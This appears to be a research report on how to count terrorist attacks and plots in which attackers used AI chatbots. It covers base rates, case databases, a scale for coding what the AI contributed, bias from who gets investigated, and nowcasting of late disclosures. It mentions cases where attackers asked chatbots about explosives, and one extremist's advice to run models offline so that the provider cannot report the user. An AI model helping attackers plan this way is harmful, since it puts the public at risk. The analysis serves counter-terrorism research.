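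Europol relies on each member state's law, so whether a borderline case counts as terrorism depends on prosecutors. Some of these cases involve the Com network, a loose set of online communities whose members encourage one another to commit extortion, arson, stabbings and murder, often for status rather than a cause. Several EU states have classed some incidents linked to the network, such as incitement, as terrorist offenses, but other violent acts may have been recorded as ordinary crime. The same uncertainty applies to sabotage by proxies recruited by hostile states, because they may not know what the operation is for.

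Differences in what countries call terrorism can also affect the totals for familiar kinds of violence. Italy reported 11 of the EU's 12 left-wing and anarchist attacks in 2025, and Germany reported none. We can't tell from these figures whether Italy had more anarchist violence or was more willing to call it terrorism. These attacks mainly damaged buildings and vehicles and caused no reported casualties, but they made up half of the 22 attacks completed in the EU that year. An analyst counting only violence against people would therefore start with a base rate about half as large.

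An analyst has to use the same definition to count AI-assisted attacks and total attacks. Tech Against Terrorism's list of AI-related cases, for instance, includes mass violence that is not terrorism, so dividing the cases on it by a count of terrorist attacks would overstate the share in which attackers used AI.

### Foiled plots

The GTD includes attacks that someone attempted and failed to complete, but not plots that police stopped beforehand. Europol reports all three outcomes, which makes it possible to see what the exclusion does. The EU's figures first need a correction. The published total for 2023 is 120 attacks, but France had sent in three years of separatist attacks at once, and 26 of them took place in 2021 and 2022. Without those 26, the figures are as follows:

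| EU attacks | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 72 | 34 | 22 |
| Failed | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Foiled | 13 | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 94 | 58 | 45 |

Under the GTD's rule, the EU had 39 attacks in 2024 and 25 in 2025, a fall of 36 percent. The fall is 22 percent if foiled plots are included, because those rose slightly. If AI leads more people to start plots and police stop most of them, as in the earlier example, only a record that includes foiled plots could reveal the increase.

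The mix of attackers also affects the share of attacks that are completed. That share fell from 59 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2025, partly because left-wing and anarchist attacks, which police rarely stop in advance, became less common. Among jihadist attacks, the completed share rose from 6 of 24 to 9 of 24, so the overall fall does not by itself show that police were doing better or that plotters were less capable. Similarly, most of the apparent collapse in violence since 2023 comes from a drop in separatist attacks. Without those, the EU had 28 completed attacks in 2023, 30 in 2024 and 22 in 2025.

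Counts of foiled plots are also less reliable than counts of attacks. An explosion is hard to miss, but somebody has to decide when preparations amount to a plot. Police in the EU made 53 arrests in 2025 for preparing jihadist attacks, while member states reported only 15 foiled jihadist attacks. Some plots had several suspects, but countries probably also differ in what they count as a plot. France and Austria together reported 17 of the 20 foiled attacks of all types. Germany reported none, although Europol describes the arrest there of a man suspected of preparing a serious act of violence after firearms training with Hezbollah. The Institute for Economics & Peace, using different data, finds that authorities foiled 68 percent of adult-only plots between 2022 and 2025, compared with 44 percent of all attacks and plots in Europol's figures for 2025.

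It is best to keep two series, one of attempted or completed attacks and one of foiled plots. The first gives a more reliable base rate. The second can show whether the number of plots is changing, if the rules for recording them stay the same.

### Why conflict zones and the West need separate series

The West accounted for 1.8 percent of the world's terrorist attacks in 2025 and 1 percent of the deaths. Even a doubling there would be too small to notice in a world total that changed by about 22 percent in a single year.

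War in a single country can outweigh changes everywhere else in the worldwide count. Attacks in Myanmar fell by 85 percent in 2024, to 67. That drop of about 380 attacks is seven times the West's yearly total. Pakistan had 1,045 attacks in 2025, more than a third of the world total and six times as many as in 2020. The Institute links the increase partly to the Taliban's return to power in Afghanistan and Pakistan's strained relations with its neighbors. A worldwide study that began in 2020 could easily mistake the effects of these political changes for effects of chatbots.

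The attackers also differ between regions. In the West, lone attackers carried out 93 percent of fatal attacks over the last five years, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace. In the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara that accounts for over half of all terrorism deaths, much of the violence comes from armed groups that storm military bases and seize towns. A chatbot might replace the accomplice or instructor whom a lone attacker lacks, but an insurgent group already has both and would be more likely to use AI for other purposes, such as translation or operating drones. An average across the two regions would therefore not describe the effect of AI in either one.

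A drop in attacks is normally good news in the West, but the Institute warns that the lower 2025 figures for sub-Saharan Africa hide territorial gains by jihadists. These groups are attacking civilians less in order to win support in areas they have recently taken. If AI had helped such a group gain ground, recorded attacks might have fallen.

Researchers should fix the two lists of countries before they look at the data. The Institute uses UCDP data to classify countries with 25 to 1,000 conflict deaths in a year as having a minor conflict and those with more as being at war. Under such a rule, a country can move from one list to the other as its violence changes. A country that becomes more violent can then drop off the peaceful list, which makes that list look safer.

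### A working base rate

A base rate is the number of attacks to expect if AI had no effect. Strictly speaking, none of the totals for 2023 to 2025 is a base rate, because chatbots were already in wide use. If AI had raised Western attacks by 10 percent in 2025, the base rate would have been about 48, not the 53 recorded. The total for 2022 is some help, because that was the last year before chatbots became common. The Institute originally counted 23 Western attacks in 2023 and reported that this was 55 percent below the year before, which implies about 51 attacks in 2022.

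About 50 attacks a year is therefore a reasonable working figure for the West, close to the counts for 2022, 2024 and 2025. Narrower populations have much lower rates. The United States had 13 attacks in 2025, and the EU had 25 that were completed or failed.

The choice of comparison years can still determine whether attacks appear to have risen or fallen. The 53 attacks in 2025 are about 4 percent above 2022, 66 percent above 2023, 30 percent below the average since 2007, and 70 percent below the 2017 peak. The count also fell from about 51 to 32 and then rose back to 52, and any effect of AI would have to stand out against year-to-year changes of that size.

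## Establishing which attackers used AI

The West has about 50 terrorist attacks a year. Judging AI's part in them requires knowing how many of the attackers used it and what it did for them. Most of the public evidence comes from lists that researchers have compiled from police statements, court filings and news reports. These lists show that some attackers use chatbots, but they can't show how common this is because they include only cases in which somebody had already found AI use.

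### The case collections

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism's list had more than 30 cases, which were linked to more than 70 deaths and involved at least 11 AI tools. The list covers mass violence as well as terrorism, but not propaganda. *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*, a Czech news report published by Novinky.cz in November, gave the same totals for cases and deaths.

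The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research center in The Hague, uses a narrower scope. Its *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026, analyzes twelve violent plots in which the plotters had help from chatbots. ICCT looked for operational uses in Europe and North America and identified at least eleven such plots since the beginning of 2025.

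In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, published in Militant Wire, Broekaert and Webber (2025) draw on their own database of that year's plots and attacks in which extremists used AI for planning. They found that extremists used it to learn about weapons and secrecy, generate pictures of the attack they had in mind, and refine their tactics in conversation. They also report a notable rise in such incidents, although a database covering one year cannot establish a rise by itself.

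Two other collections cover every kind of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database's editors write up cases from news reports and apply a "but-for" rule, which requires that the harm would not have happened without the AI system, though they make exceptions, such as *Incident 886*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to collect and classify news stories about AI incidents and hazards.

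| Collection | Violence covered | How a case gets in | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Against Terrorism | Terrorism, violent extremism and mass violence | AI served as an operational assistant | More than 30 cases |
| ICCT | Terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America | Chatbots supported the plot | 12 plots analyzed |
| Militant Wire | Terrorist and extremist plots and attacks in 2025 | Plotters used AI for operational planning | One year's cases |
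| AI Incident Database | Any harm from AI | Editors apply the "but-for" rule, with exceptions | Not limited to attacks |
| OECD monitor | Any harm or hazard from AI | Software classifies news stories | Not limited to attacks |

The OECD monitor is the least suitable for counting attacks. For example, its entry *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026) is based on a news article about studies of terrorists' AI use. The software labeled it an "incident" because the article mentioned deaths and damage. One entry can therefore cover many attacks, or attacks that already have their own entries. The collections also overlap, so adding their totals would count some attacks several times.

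### What "linked" deaths are

A death is linked to AI if the attacker used AI, whether or not AI caused the death. Suppose chatbots made their users 50 percent more likely to complete an attack but did not change how many people each attack killed. AI would then have added (1.5 − 1) ÷ 1.5, or a third, of these users' attacks, and about 23 of the 70 deaths that Tech Against Terrorism linked to AI would be additional. If chatbots made their users 10 percent more likely to complete an attack, about six of the 70 would be additional. If chatbots had no effect, none would be.

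The link between an attacker's use of AI and the attack can be loose, as in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. According to Novinky.cz, OpenAI closed the attacker's account eight months before the attack. To judge whether ChatGPT contributed to the eight deaths, an investigator would need to know what the attacker learned or decided while using it, and what else contributed to the attack over the following eight months.

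The cases on the list averaged 2.3 deaths each (70 deaths in 30 cases), compared with 1.08 deaths per terrorist attack in the West in 2025, but this difference is not evidence that AI makes attacks deadlier. The list is not limited to terrorism or to the West, and deadly attacks are more likely to attract the kind of investigation that uncovers chatbot use.

### A scale for coding AI's contribution

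"Used AI" can mean many things, so a useful record has to describe what the attacker got from the AI. The following five-point scale is one way to do this.

| Code | What the chatbot contributed | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Irrelevant | Nothing. The attacker owned or used a chatbot, but not for the attack, or it refused to help | Account or device records |
| 1. General information | Facts that a web search would have supplied about as easily | The chatbot's answers |
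| 2. Specific help | Advice fitted to the plot, such as the choice of a target or the solution to a problem | The answers, and signs that the attacker followed them |
| 3. Replaced a missing skill | Something for which the attacker would otherwise have needed training or an accomplice | The same, plus the attacker's background |
| 4. Probably decisive | Help without which the attack would probably have failed | The same, plus the attacker's other options |

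Codes 3 and 4 differ because an attacker may not need a skill he lacks. A novice might learn a difficult method from a chatbot when a simpler one would have worked just as well. Code 4 is close to the "but-for" rule of the AI Incident Database.

The coder should judge AI assistance by the chatbot's answers, not the attacker's questions. The questions show what the attacker wanted, but the chatbot may have refused or answered wrongly, or the attacker may have ignored the answer. If the answers are unknown, the coder should record a range. Two people should code each case independently, because much depends on judgment.

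Encouragement should be recorded in its own column, separate from technical help. British police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, after he had discussed a plan to kill the Queen with a chatbot "girlfriend." In a case like this, whether he would have gone to Windsor without those conversations matters more than whether he learned anything from them. A scale of technical help would give the case a low code even if the conversations had been decisive.

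### Four attacks on the scale

The Las Vegas case has the best public evidence. On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a Green Beret, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel. He died, and seven other people were hurt. Within about a week, the police released his ChatGPT logs from the morning and early afternoon of December 27. According to the AI Incident Database, he looked for information on explosives, ammunition and fireworks regulations, and the answers were reportedly general and available from other public sources, so the case is code 1. His military training also makes it less likely that ChatGPT supplied a skill he lacked. The database's editors question whether the case meets their "but-for" rule, and say they included it because it was one of the first prominent attacks linked to generative AI.

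The evidence is thinner for the May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1490* (2026), which is about another attack, lists Palm Springs as a similar case in which someone allegedly used a chatbot to research explosive materials. If the allegation is correct, the case belongs at code 1 or 2, depending on whether the chatbot's answers were general or helped with the particular bomb. A coder who hasn't seen those answers can't rule out a higher code or a refusal.

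*Incident 1490* concerns an alleged attack in Tira, a city in Israel, on March 5, 2025. A 16-year-old allegedly entered the police station with a knife and tried to stab a Border Police officer. Prosecutors charged him in juvenile court with attempted aggravated assault as an act of terror, and reportedly alleged that he had consulted ChatGPT about possible attacks and courses of action. ChatGPT's answers are not public, so the code could range from 0, if it refused, to 2, if it helped him choose the target or the method. Code 3 is unlikely, because a teenager would not need a chatbot's help to attack someone with a knife.

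The November 2025 car bombing near Delhi's Red Fort is the most likely of the four to deserve a high code. India's National Investigation Agency alleges that the accused, who had links to al-Qaeda, used ChatGPT to get instructions for making weapons. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism also connects ChatGPT to the attack. If the allegations are correct, the attack is at least code 2.

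OECD's *AI Misused for Terror Engineering in Delhi Red Fort Blast* goes further and calls AI's role "pivotal." But the OECD's software wrote that assessment from a news article, and the OECD warns readers not to treat such entries as its official view. Some of the help that investigators describe also concerned weapons other than a car bomb. To justify code 3 or 4, investigators would have to show that ChatGPT's instructions were used to build the bomb that exploded, and that the group could not have built it using its members' own knowledge or YouTube, which the main accused allegedly also used.

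On the public evidence, none of the four attacks clearly reaches code 3. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, similarly concluded that none of the cases known by September 2025 appeared to show AI providing a capability that would have been hard to get another way. He discussed the Las Vegas case, a school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, and a man arrested for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks in New York. At least two of the three may not have been terrorism. Wells wrote two months before the Delhi bombing, which is the case most likely to contradict his conclusion.

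### How many attackers would use chatbots anyway

Attackers use chatbots partly because everybody else does, and forgetting this is the most common error in reading these cases. ISD, a research group that studies extremism, reports in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) that conversational AI has "rapidly become embedded in everyday digital life." Wells expects AI to turn up more often in terrorism investigations even if terrorists make no special effort to adopt it, partly because many people now ask a chatbot what they used to ask a search engine.

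Suppose a country has had 20 attackers, and half of the people of the same age and sex use chatbots. If AI has no effect on who attacks, we'd expect about 10 of the attackers to use them too, and chance variation would keep the number between 6 and 14 about 96 percent of the time. A newspaper could truthfully report that ten terrorists had used AI, even though we'd expect that number if AI made no difference.

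Growth in ordinary chatbot use also creates an apparent surge in AI-linked attacks. If the share of chatbot users in the group attackers come from rises from 10 to 50 percent in two years, the expected number of users among 20 attackers rises from 2 to 10, although there are still 20 attacks. If each attack kills two people, the number of AI-linked deaths rises from 4 to 20.

The comparison group has to match the attackers in age, because chatbot use differs by age. Wells notes that young people are driving much of its growth, and Hadley, of Tech Against Terrorism, told DW (*Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, 2026) that a large proportion of the people being radicalized in Europe and the United States are teenagers or children. Suppose that 30 percent of all adults use chatbots, compared with 50 percent of the attackers' age group. An analyst who used the figure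 for all adults would expect 6 users among 20 attackers. If she found 10, the number expected for their age group, she would report a statistically significant excess, because the probability of finding 10 or more at the 30 percent rate is just under 5 percent. The excess would come entirely from the attackers' youth.

The survey also has to ask about the same behavior that investigators record. If 70 percent of young people have tried a chatbot and 50 percent use one every week, then among 20 attackers we would expect 14 who have tried one and 10 who use one weekly. An old account on an attacker's phone shows only that its owner once tried a chatbot, so the comparison is with the 70 percent. The survey should come from about the same months as the attacks, because these percentages change quickly.

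Use in preparing an attack (codes 1 to 4) needs a different comparison, since many people who use chatbots for homework would never ask one about a target. One approach starts from how attackers did their research before chatbots existed. If 80 percent of them used the internet to prepare, and half of the people their age now take such questions to a chatbot, we would expect 0.8 × 0.5 × 20 = 8 of the 20 attackers to have used one in their preparations. Chatbots would then have replaced search engines for some attackers, but we still wouldn't know whether those attackers had become more dangerous.

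Even a large effect might be invisible in 20 cases. Suppose chatbots make their users 50 percent more likely to carry out an attack, and half of all would-be attackers use them. The users' share of attacks would then be

(0.5 × 1.5) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5) = 0.6

That is 12 attackers out of 20 instead of 10, and well within the range of chance.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

So far there seem to be too few known cases. At about 50 attacks a year, the West would have had roughly 90 between January 2025 and October 2026. The eleven plots ICCT lists in Europe and North America would be about 12 percent of that number even if all of them had ended in attacks, and some did not. If half of the attackers had used chatbots to prepare, there would have been about 45 such cases.

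Few AI-assisted plots have been documented. Wells argues that terrorists have been slow to adopt AI, whereas organized criminals quickly took it up for fraud. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, argue that the small number reflects what outsiders are able to see. Both explanations could be true, but if the second is the main one, better detection alone could quadruple the number of known cases.

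The number of attackers known to have used AI will rise if investigators check for it more often. Suppose ten attackers a year use chatbots, and the police check for chat logs in 20 percent of cases one year and 80 percent the next. The number of known users would rise from two to eight. One expert told a British parliamentary inquiry that court filings increasingly contain chat logs, according to DW. This could mean more suspects are using chatbots, or more detectives are asking for the logs.

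Press interest has a similar effect, because the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both depend on news reports. Reporters now treat a stabbing as a technology story as well as a crime story if the attacker used ChatGPT, but few would mention that he used a search engine. Lawsuits may also reveal chat logs, but only for attacks that lead to a lawsuit. DW reported in July 2026 that British Columbia planned to sue OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge.

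Some of the evidence comes from people with a reason to exaggerate or shift blame. According to Wells, the man arrested over the New York subway bomb claimed he had "used AI" to help make it. A suspect may say this because it is true or because he wants a company to share the responsibility. A coder should look for the logs before accepting the claim.

Secrecy, by contrast, can hide attackers' use of AI. Security agencies often do not say how a suspect used it. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI in the potential planning, but ICCT notes that the details are still concealed. Courts may seal evidence, especially when the defendant is a minor, and many foiled plots never become public. Agencies may also disclose details only long after the attack.

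AI companies can't see, and so can't report, what people do with models run offline. Broekaert and Clarke found that a user of a chat server run by Islamic State supporters had recommended locally run models because an AI company "may report you to the feds." Police may still find such a model on a seized computer, but they have no provider to ask for the conversations. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers who used well-known chatbots under their own names. If careful attackers are also more capable, estimates based on the known cases may understate how much AI can help.

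It can also be unclear what counts as a plot. In April 2025, authorities in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State sympathizer on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. According to Broekaert and Clarke, investigators found no imminent plot, only ChatGPT logs with violent fantasies and questions about explosives. Without the logs, there might have been no case to count. Chatbots can therefore increase the number of recorded plots by leaving evidence of thoughts that people previously kept to themselves. This is another reason to keep plots and attacks in separate data series.

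There is also no list of attacks in which investigators looked for AI use and found none, so readers can't tell those from attacks in which nobody looked. Suppose that, of 53 attacks, investigators found AI use in 12, looked and found none in 8, and did not report either way in 33. AI was then used in 60 percent of the 20 attacks with a reported finding. Across all 53, the share could be anywhere from 23 percent, if AI was used in none of the other 33, to 85 percent, if it was used in all of them. The 60 percent figure is reliable only if signs of AI use did not affect which cases police checked, and they probably did.

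### Efficiency or new capability

Three security researchers at Coventry University argued in the journal CTC Sentinel in May 2026 that AI makes terrorists more efficient but hardly more capable. They judged AI by what it enables terrorists to do, how easily they can get it, and what it achieves in practice. They accepted that chatbots are cheap, widely available and easy to use, and that terrorists are using them more, but had doubts about their effect on capability and results.

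The Coventry researchers argue that chatbots help attackers with research and reconnaissance by making better use of information that was already online. Long before ChatGPT, terrorists could study a target from a laptop. A chatbot makes this faster, but it also produces false information, and the user may leave a trail for the police. The researchers also argue that lack of information was rarely the main obstacle to new weapons. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but has never demonstrated a serious operational capability. Attackers turned to knives and vehicles while officials worried about such weapons and cyberterrorism.

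Hadley, whose organization compiled the tracker, agrees that a determined person will eventually find most information. But he told DW that AI changes "speed, ease and comprehensiveness," so people who lacked time, resources or ability can get further. He compares a chatbot to a coach rather than a manual. In *Guardrails Under Test*, he adds that arrests and prosecutions are a lagging indicator, because they reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only cases that led to a charge. The absence of high codes in current case files would then be weak evidence about current attackers.

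Broekaert and Webber, who compiled the Militant Wire list, are closer to the skeptics than its headline about a surge suggests. Broekaert and Clarke write that when Islamic State supporters use AI for planning, they mostly use it as other people do for work, to break complex material into practical steps. They expect AI to make the likelier kinds of attack only moderately more severe. Unlike the skeptics, they argue that small efficiencies can add up, for instance if plotters spend less time on routine tasks and more on the attack. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a study by Juelich that also finds that AI may help terrorist groups today only with planning attacks and troubleshooting.

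Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that he expects many more attacks that involve AI but does not think AI will lead to a lot more attacks. If he is right, cases with codes 1 and 2 should increase as ordinary chatbot use does, while codes 3 and 4 stay rare. If Hadley is right about people who previously lacked the ability, code 3 should become more common, especially among attackers with no training and no accomplices.

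Even if the skeptics are right about capability, AI could still raise attack rates by shortening preparation, which gives the police less time to discover a plot. Suppose they have a 10 percent chance of discovering a plot in each month of preparation. A plot that takes six months has a 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, chance of going undetected. If a chatbot cuts the preparation to two months, the chance rises to 0.9², or 81 percent. The plotter is then about 50 percent more likely to reach the day of the attack, even if he learned nothing he could not have found in a library. The gain would be smaller if most of the delay came from buying materials or working up the nerve, or if the chats themselves alerted the police. A coder who recorded only what the plotter learned would give him a 1 or a 2, so the file should also include the dates on which he began planning and first consulted a chatbot.

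## Correcting for late and missing reports

A case file also needs the date the public learned that the attacker had used AI, which can be months after the attack. Until then, databases don't list the attack as AI-assisted. A count of AI-assisted attacks in a recent period is therefore usually too low at first and rises as AI use in more attacks becomes public.

### Two delays

One delay is the time between an attack and its appearance in a database. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the Global Terrorism Index released its 2025 figures on March 19, 2026, so an attack on December 31 appeared after 78 days and one on January 1 after 442 days. Some attacks may take longer to appear, which could be one reason the Index later raised its Western total for 2023.

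The other delay runs from an attack to the first public report that AI was involved. It depends on when police search the attacker's devices, when prosecutors file charges, and sometimes on what emerges at trial. Three of the attacks discussed above have dates clear enough to measure it:

| Attack | Date | First report of AI use | Delay | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | January 1, 2025 | January 7, 2025 | 6 days | Police briefing |
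| Palm Springs | May 17, 2025 | About June 4, 2025 | About 18 days | Charges against an alleged supplier |
| Red Fort, Delhi | November 10, 2025 | May 22, 2026, or a few days earlier | At most 193 days | Charge sheet |

The Las Vegas date comes from Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025). *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reported the Palm Springs charges on June 4, and the AI Incident Database lists the FBI's statement about an AI chat program among the news reports on those charges. Deccan Chronicle's *NIA* dates the Delhi charge sheet to May 14, 185 days after the bombing. The Week's *Were ChatGPT, YouTube used for Delhi Red Fort blast?* (2026) described the charge sheet's claims about ChatGPT eight days later.

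Three cases are too few for a reliable average, but they show that the delay can vary from less than a week to more than six months. The Las Vegas attacker died, and the Palm Springs bomber probably did too (Hernandez, 2025, *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died*). Police may speak more freely when they don't have to protect a trial of the attacker. If so, delays will be longer in places where more attackers survive.

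The table also makes delays look shorter than they are. If a court reveals in 2028 that someone who attacked in 2025 had used a chatbot, that delay of about three years cannot appear in a table made in 2026. Statisticians call this right truncation, and it affects any estimate of delay based only on cases that have already come to light.

Reports may reveal that someone used a chatbot before they reveal what it contributed. When ICCT wrote about the Montreal arrest two months later, an analyst could count the case as AI-related but could not yet code it on the five-point scale.

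A foiled plot has no attack date, so measuring its reporting delay requires a rule for choosing another starting date. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1625*, about an alleged plot against the Louvre, gives April 28, 2026, as the incident date but does not explain what happened that day. It was not the day French authorities charged the suspect, because they did so on a Monday and April 28 was a Tuesday. The date of arrest is probably the best choice, since it is usually public. But OECD's *French Teen Used ChatGPT to Plan Terrorist Attacks*, about a 17-year-old in the Sarthe region, does not give an arrest date, so it cannot be used to measure the delay.

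### How late reports and growing attention distort a trend

Late reports make the newest period look too low, while investigators' growing interest in chat logs makes recent periods look too high compared with older ones. The number of known cases combines both effects:

known cases = actual cases × share ever disclosed × share of those disclosed so far

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten attackers used AI in an early quarter and ten did so in the latest one. In the early quarter police rarely looked for chat logs, so only 40 percent of cases ever came out, but all of those are public by now. In the latest quarter police look more often and 80 percent will eventually come out, but only half of those have done so. The known totals are

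early quarter: 10 × 0.4 × 1 = 4

latest quarter: 10 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4

The known totals are equal, which correctly suggests no change, but only because two errors cancel. An analyst who corrected for lateness alone would raise the latest figure from four to eight and wrongly report that AI-assisted attacks had doubled. Analysts who correct for late reports therefore also need to check separately how hard investigators looked.

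Delays also distort the share of attacks that involve AI, because databases record attacks sooner than investigators disclose AI use. Suppose a country had 50 attacks in a year, and 20 of them involved AI. Three months later, a database contains 45 of the attacks, but investigators have disclosed only eight of the AI cases. The apparent share is 8 ÷ 45, or 18 percent, when the true share is 40 percent.

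### The reporting triangle

Epidemiologists have the same problem with infections, because patients who fall ill this week may not enter the records until next month. They estimate how many events have happened but have not yet been reported, a method called nowcasting. It starts with a table called a reporting triangle. Insurers use the same table for claims and call it a run-off triangle, according to *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (2019).

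For AI-assisted attacks, each row would be the quarter in which the attacks took place, and each column would be the number of quarters until disclosure. The following invented example assumes that every disclosure comes within three quarters of the attack and that the analyst is working at the end of quarter 6.

| Quarter of attack | Same quarter | 1 later | 2 later | 3 later | Known so far | Estimated total |
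|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | ? | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | ? | ? | 7 | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | ? | ? | ? | 6 | 15 |

The question marks stand for disclosures that have not happened yet. The known totals fall from 12 in quarter 3 to 6 in quarter 6, but cases from the later quarters have had less time to be disclosed.

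To correct for this, the analyst first estimates how quickly investigators normally disclose cases. Quarters 1 to 3 are complete and contain 30 cases. Investigators disclosed 12 of them, or 40 percent, in the quarter of the attack, another 30 percent one quarter later, 20 percent after two quarters and 10 percent after three. The share disclosed so far should therefore be 40 percent for quarter 6, 70 percent for quarter 5 and 90 percent for quarter 4.

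The next step is to divide each known total by its share:

quarter 6: 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15

quarter 5: 7 ÷ 0.70 = 10

quarter 4: 9 ÷ 0.90 = 10

The apparent fall has become a possible rise, with about nine cases from quarter 6 still to come.

*Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that also learns from the incomplete rows. It fills in the blanks from left to right. For attacks in quarters 1 to 5, investigators disclosed 20 cases in the quarter of the attack and 15 in the next quarter, or three later disclosures for every four immediate ones. Quarter 6 had six immediate disclosures, so the analyst expects 4.5 in the next quarter. Repeating the procedure gives 3 and 1.5 for the last two columns, and the total is again 15.

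When no cases are known, simple division gives an estimate of zero, because zero divided by any share is zero. Johnson and colleagues adjust their formula for this. The adjustment would matter for terrorism, where many quarters will begin with no known cases.

### How wide the interval is

An estimate of 15 from six known cases is very uncertain. Suppose each case independently has a 40 percent chance of being public by now. If the true total were 7, the chance that six or more would be public is only about 2 percent. If it were 29, the chance that six or fewer would be public is also about 2 percent. Ruling out totals of 7 or fewer and 29 or more on this basis leaves a 95 percent interval of 8 to 28.

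That interval includes the totals for all the earlier quarters, so the data are compatible with no change as well as with a large increase. The real uncertainty is greater, because the 40 percent is an estimate based on 12 immediate disclosures in 30 cases. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 59 percent. The estimate for quarter 6 would be 26 at the lowest share and 10 at the highest, before allowing for chance variation in quarter 6 itself.

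Actual data would be thinner, because ICCT's eleven plots since the start of 2025 average one or two a quarter. With two known cases and the same 40 percent share, the estimate is five and the interval runs from 2 to 15. The West has only about 13 attacks a quarter, so the interval would include almost every possible count. Combining quarters into years would help but would delay noticing a change.

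Johnson and colleagues base their intervals on past errors. They repeat the calculation using only the data available on earlier dates, then measure how far the results were from what was eventually reported. By default, their method uses data covering three times the longest delay. If disclosures can take 18 months, that means four and a half years of data, but ChatGPT has been public for only about four years. The method also lets analysts use delays from another dataset when their own is sparse. A researcher could, for example, use delays from a larger set of murder cases involving chatbots, but would need to show that police and courts disclose AI use as quickly in those cases as in terrorism cases.

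### When the correction fails

The basic method assumes that cases become known at the same speed as before. Suppose police start searching phones sooner, so that 60 percent of cases become known in the first quarter instead of 40 percent. If six cases are known by then, the total is probably about 10, but an analyst using the old share would estimate 15. If courts instead began sealing more evidence and the share fell to 20 percent, the total would be about 30, twice the estimate.

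The triangle can give some warning of such a change. Disclosures made in the same calendar quarter lie along a diagonal. For example, the diagonal for quarter 6 includes cases from quarter 5 disclosed one quarter later and cases from quarter 6 disclosed immediately. If investigators everywhere suddenly pay more attention to AI, the numbers should rise along the whole diagonal, including for old attacks. A rise only in the latest row, which covers the most recent attacks, would fit a real increase better, although new rules that apply only to new investigations could produce the same pattern.

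Models can also let reporting delays change over time. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) does this and assumes that the pattern of delays changes smoothly. That assumption suits an epidemic with many reports a week better than terrorism, where a single new police guideline or sealed trial could change the pattern abruptly.

More complicated models will not necessarily do better. *Nowcasting officially reported highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreak counts* (Xiang and Zhu, 2026) tested twelve methods on reports of bird flu, where only 7.6 percent of a week's outbreaks were visible when the week ended. Its main neural network scored 6.9 percent worse than a simpler statistical model. The method that did best overall did worse than the simpler model in places with very little reporting history, and AI-assisted attacks usually have very little too. For estimates made in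 the week of the outbreaks, a network that used the partial count did worse than a matching one that ignored it. When very few cases are public, it may be better to leave the latest quarter blank.

No version of the triangle can recover cases that never come out. In a simulation, Xiang and Zhu deleted a quarter of the outbreaks before anyone reported them, and no method could recover those outbreaks. An attacker who used an offline model and destroyed his computer presents the same problem. In the invented example, 15 is an estimate of the cases that will eventually become public. If only half of all cases ever do, the number of attackers who used AI would be about 30, but the data in the triangle would not show this.

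### Giving every attack the same follow-up

An analyst can avoid estimating the missing cases by allowing the same amount of time after each attack for any AI use to be disclosed. Under an 18-month rule, an attack counts as AI-assisted only if someone disclosed the AI use within 18 months. The analyst ignores later disclosures about older attacks because newer attacks have had less time for disclosures to appear. Xiang and Zhu used a 52-week limit for bird flu.

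Requiring 18 months of follow-up delays the results. On December 5, 2026, only attacks up to June 5, 2025, had that much follow-up. Las Vegas and Palm Springs therefore qualify, but the Red Fort bombing would not enter the comparison until May 2027. A six-month rule would give results much sooner, but the Red Fort attack would then count as one without known AI use, because the charge sheet came four days after the limit. Researchers should therefore set the limit in the registered plan before anyone sees which cases it excludes.

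Following attacks from each year for the same length of time removes the bias against recent attacks if disclosure takes as long as it did before. It does not correct for growing attention, which would still give the later year more known cases after 18 months.

### Re-examining older attacks

Researchers can correct for investigators' growing attention to AI by having old and new attacks investigated in the same way. They would draw a random sample of attacks from each year and ask investigators to run the same device searches and make the same requests to AI companies for every attack. The sample should be random because reopening only suspicious cases would overstate how often attackers used AI.

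Suppose, again with invented numbers, that investigators originally found AI use in 2 of 20 attacks in 2023 and 8 of 20 in 2025. Under the common protocol, they find it in 6 of the 2023 attacks and 9 of the 2025 attacks. The apparent fourfold increase becomes a 50% increase, which chance could easily explain in samples this small.

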